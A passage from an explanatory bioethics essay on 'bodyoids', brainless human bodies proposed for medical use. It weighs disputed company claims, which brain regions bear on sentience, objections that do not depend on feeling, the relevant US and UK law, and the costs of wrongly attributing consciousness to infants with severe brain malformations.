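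The company denies this. It told MIT Technology Review that Schloendorn never made any statement about non-sentient human clones carried by surrogates, and that any allegation of an intent to create human clones or humans with brain damage was "categorically false". But its co-founder Alice Gilman said that the team "reserves the right to hold hypothetical futuristic discussions" about brainless clones. R3 Bio (2026) had described "full-body replacement" as a highly theoretical topic within regenerative medicine in a press release earlier in March. The company later said on its website that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research points out that the company didn't say in this statement whether the press coverage was accurate.

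What Schloendorn told investors is therefore in dispute. There is no evidence that R3 Bio has made a body of any kind, and its public work seems very far from doing so. Jose Cibelli, a researcher at Michigan State University who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, told MIT Technology Review that there were "so many barriers", including the law, safety and the lack of an artificial womb. Without one, he said, a woman would have to agree to carry a fetus that was certain to be abnormal.

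### Which parts of the brain a body needs

A body without a brain can't breathe on its own or control its temperature, so the designers of a bodyoid would have to keep the medulla and hypothalamus or replace them with machines, drugs and constant nursing.

| What the body keeps | How it would stay alive | Would it be a sentience candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| No brain | Ventilator, hormones and constant care | No, on any of Birch's five positions |
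| Medulla and pons | It might breathe and swallow, with help for temperature and hormones | Probably not, since all five positions require a midbrain or something above it |
| Medulla, pons, midbrain and hypothalamus | It could run most of its own basic functions | Yes, under the brainstem rule |

The body in the last row would have much the same brain as a child with hydranencephaly. Caregivers report that these children smile at familiar voices and cry when left alone. Nobody could honestly promise that drug tests on such a body would harm no one. Removing the cortex is therefore not enough to rule out harm, and anyone who says a bodyoid would lack the brain parts needed for pain has to say which parts those are.

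The claim could still hold for the other two designs, but those bodies would be harder to keep alive. The second is comparable to an infant with anencephaly, and most such infants die within days without intensive care. Designers would have an incentive to keep more of the brainstem, because a body that regulates itself is cheaper and probably has healthier organs.

The first design may be more feasible than it sounds. *Zombie Bioethics*, an essay against bodyoids by the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, lists what the body of a patient with total brain failure can still do on a ventilator. Such a body makes urine, fights infection and heals wounds, and a child's body keeps growing. Some pregnant women's bodies have sustained a fetus for months. Kheriaty uses these facts to argue that such patients aren't dead. The same facts suggest that a body might not need a brain if it had enough support,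 though all these patients' bodies developed with one.

A supporter's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Ethically sourced “spare” human bodies could revolutionize medicine*, list "validating the absence of consciousness" among the technical challenges. Anatomy would be a better test than behaviour, since a body that can't move can't show distress. A regulator could require that a bodyoid have neither a cortex nor a midbrain, and check this with scans and by dissecting samples. That would satisfy Birch's five positions, but not people who object for other reasons.

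### Objections that don't depend on feeling

Kheriaty thinks a bodyoid would be a human being whom someone had deliberately made profoundly disabled in order to exploit, whether or not it could feel anything. The Stanford researchers reply that a very realistic mannequin also looks human without being human. Kheriaty answers that nobody wants to test drugs on mannequins, and that a bodyoid is useful to science because it is human.

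This is a good answer to the mannequin comparison, but it doesn't show that a bodyoid would be a human being. A lab-grown human kidney is also useful because it is human, and it isn't a human being. Kheriaty needs to show that a bodyoid would be a whole living human organism. He uses evidence about patients with total brain failure to argue that a body can be such an organism without a brain, but many people who accept brain death will disagree.

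Some philosophers who give infants with anencephaly full moral status might not extend it to a bodyoid. Lee's argument for those infants depended on the embryo's genetic programme for building a brain, so it would not apply if scientists removed that programme before development began. Ashley's argument relied on the embryo developing normally at first. Both could reply that deleting a few genes from a human embryo only injures it. That reply is stronger if the scientists start with an ordinary embryo than if they build one from stem cells that never had the full programme.

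Charlesworth and his co-authors also acknowledge that bodyoids might lower the standing of real people who lack consciousness. If people got used to thinking of a human body without a cortex as spare parts, they might more easily think of a five-year-old with hydranencephaly the same way. Nobody knows how likely this is. The risk seems greater if designers keep a brainstem, because the bodyoid would then have much the same brain as the child.

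### What the law would say

Existing law was not written for bodyoids, and whether it allows them probably depends on how they are made. Many countries ban reproductive cloning. California does too, but its ban covers moving a cell's nucleus into an egg to start a pregnancy, so it might not apply to a body grown from stem cells in an artificial womb. Britain's 14-day limit on human embryo research would stop the work very early if the law treated the starting material as an embryo. The ethics of that material is also unsettled. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) discusses a framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for it.

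American law would give a bodyoid more protection than its makers might expect. Under the Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002, the word "person" in federal statutes includes any human infant who breathes or has a heartbeat after leaving its mother. A bodyoid born to a surrogate would seem to qualify, whatever its brain was like. One grown in an artificial womb would never leave a mother, so a court would have to decide whether the act applied.

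Taking its heart would also conflict with the dead donor rule, because a body with a working brainstem is alive under the standard American definition of death, as Baby Theresa was. Kheriaty thinks a body with no brain function would already count as dead, but this is less clear than he suggests. The definition requires that all functions of the brain have irreversibly stopped, and a body that never had a brain had no brain functions that could stop.

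### The costs of wrongly attributing consciousness

Treating these children as conscious can also do harm if they feel nothing. Organs from infants with anencephaly could save a small number of other babies each year. If the infants feel nothing and only sentience matters, a rule that protects them leads to other children's deaths. That is a much greater harm than giving an unneeded dose of painkiller, so someone could consistently insist on pain relief and still support changing the law on donation. This argument would not persuade most supporters of the dead donor rule, because they don't base the rule on whether the donor can feel.

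A doctor who tells a mother that her dying newborn may be in pain also causes her terrible distress, which is needless if the infant can't feel. The doctor can say instead that nobody is certain whether the infant feels pain, but that the infant will be given pain relief anyway and will be held.

The burden of treatment is the most complicated harm to weigh. A ventilator tube, repeated blood tests and surgery hurt only a child who can feel, so consciousness can be a reason to treat less, although people tend to assume it is a reason to treat more. If Baby K could feel, her six trips to the emergency department may have hurt her every time, with little to enjoy in between, whereas if she felt nothing, they burdened only her nurses and family. For a child with hydranencephaly who laughs at music, the same evidence of feeling is a reason to fit a shunt and treat her seizures, because she has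 good years to gain.
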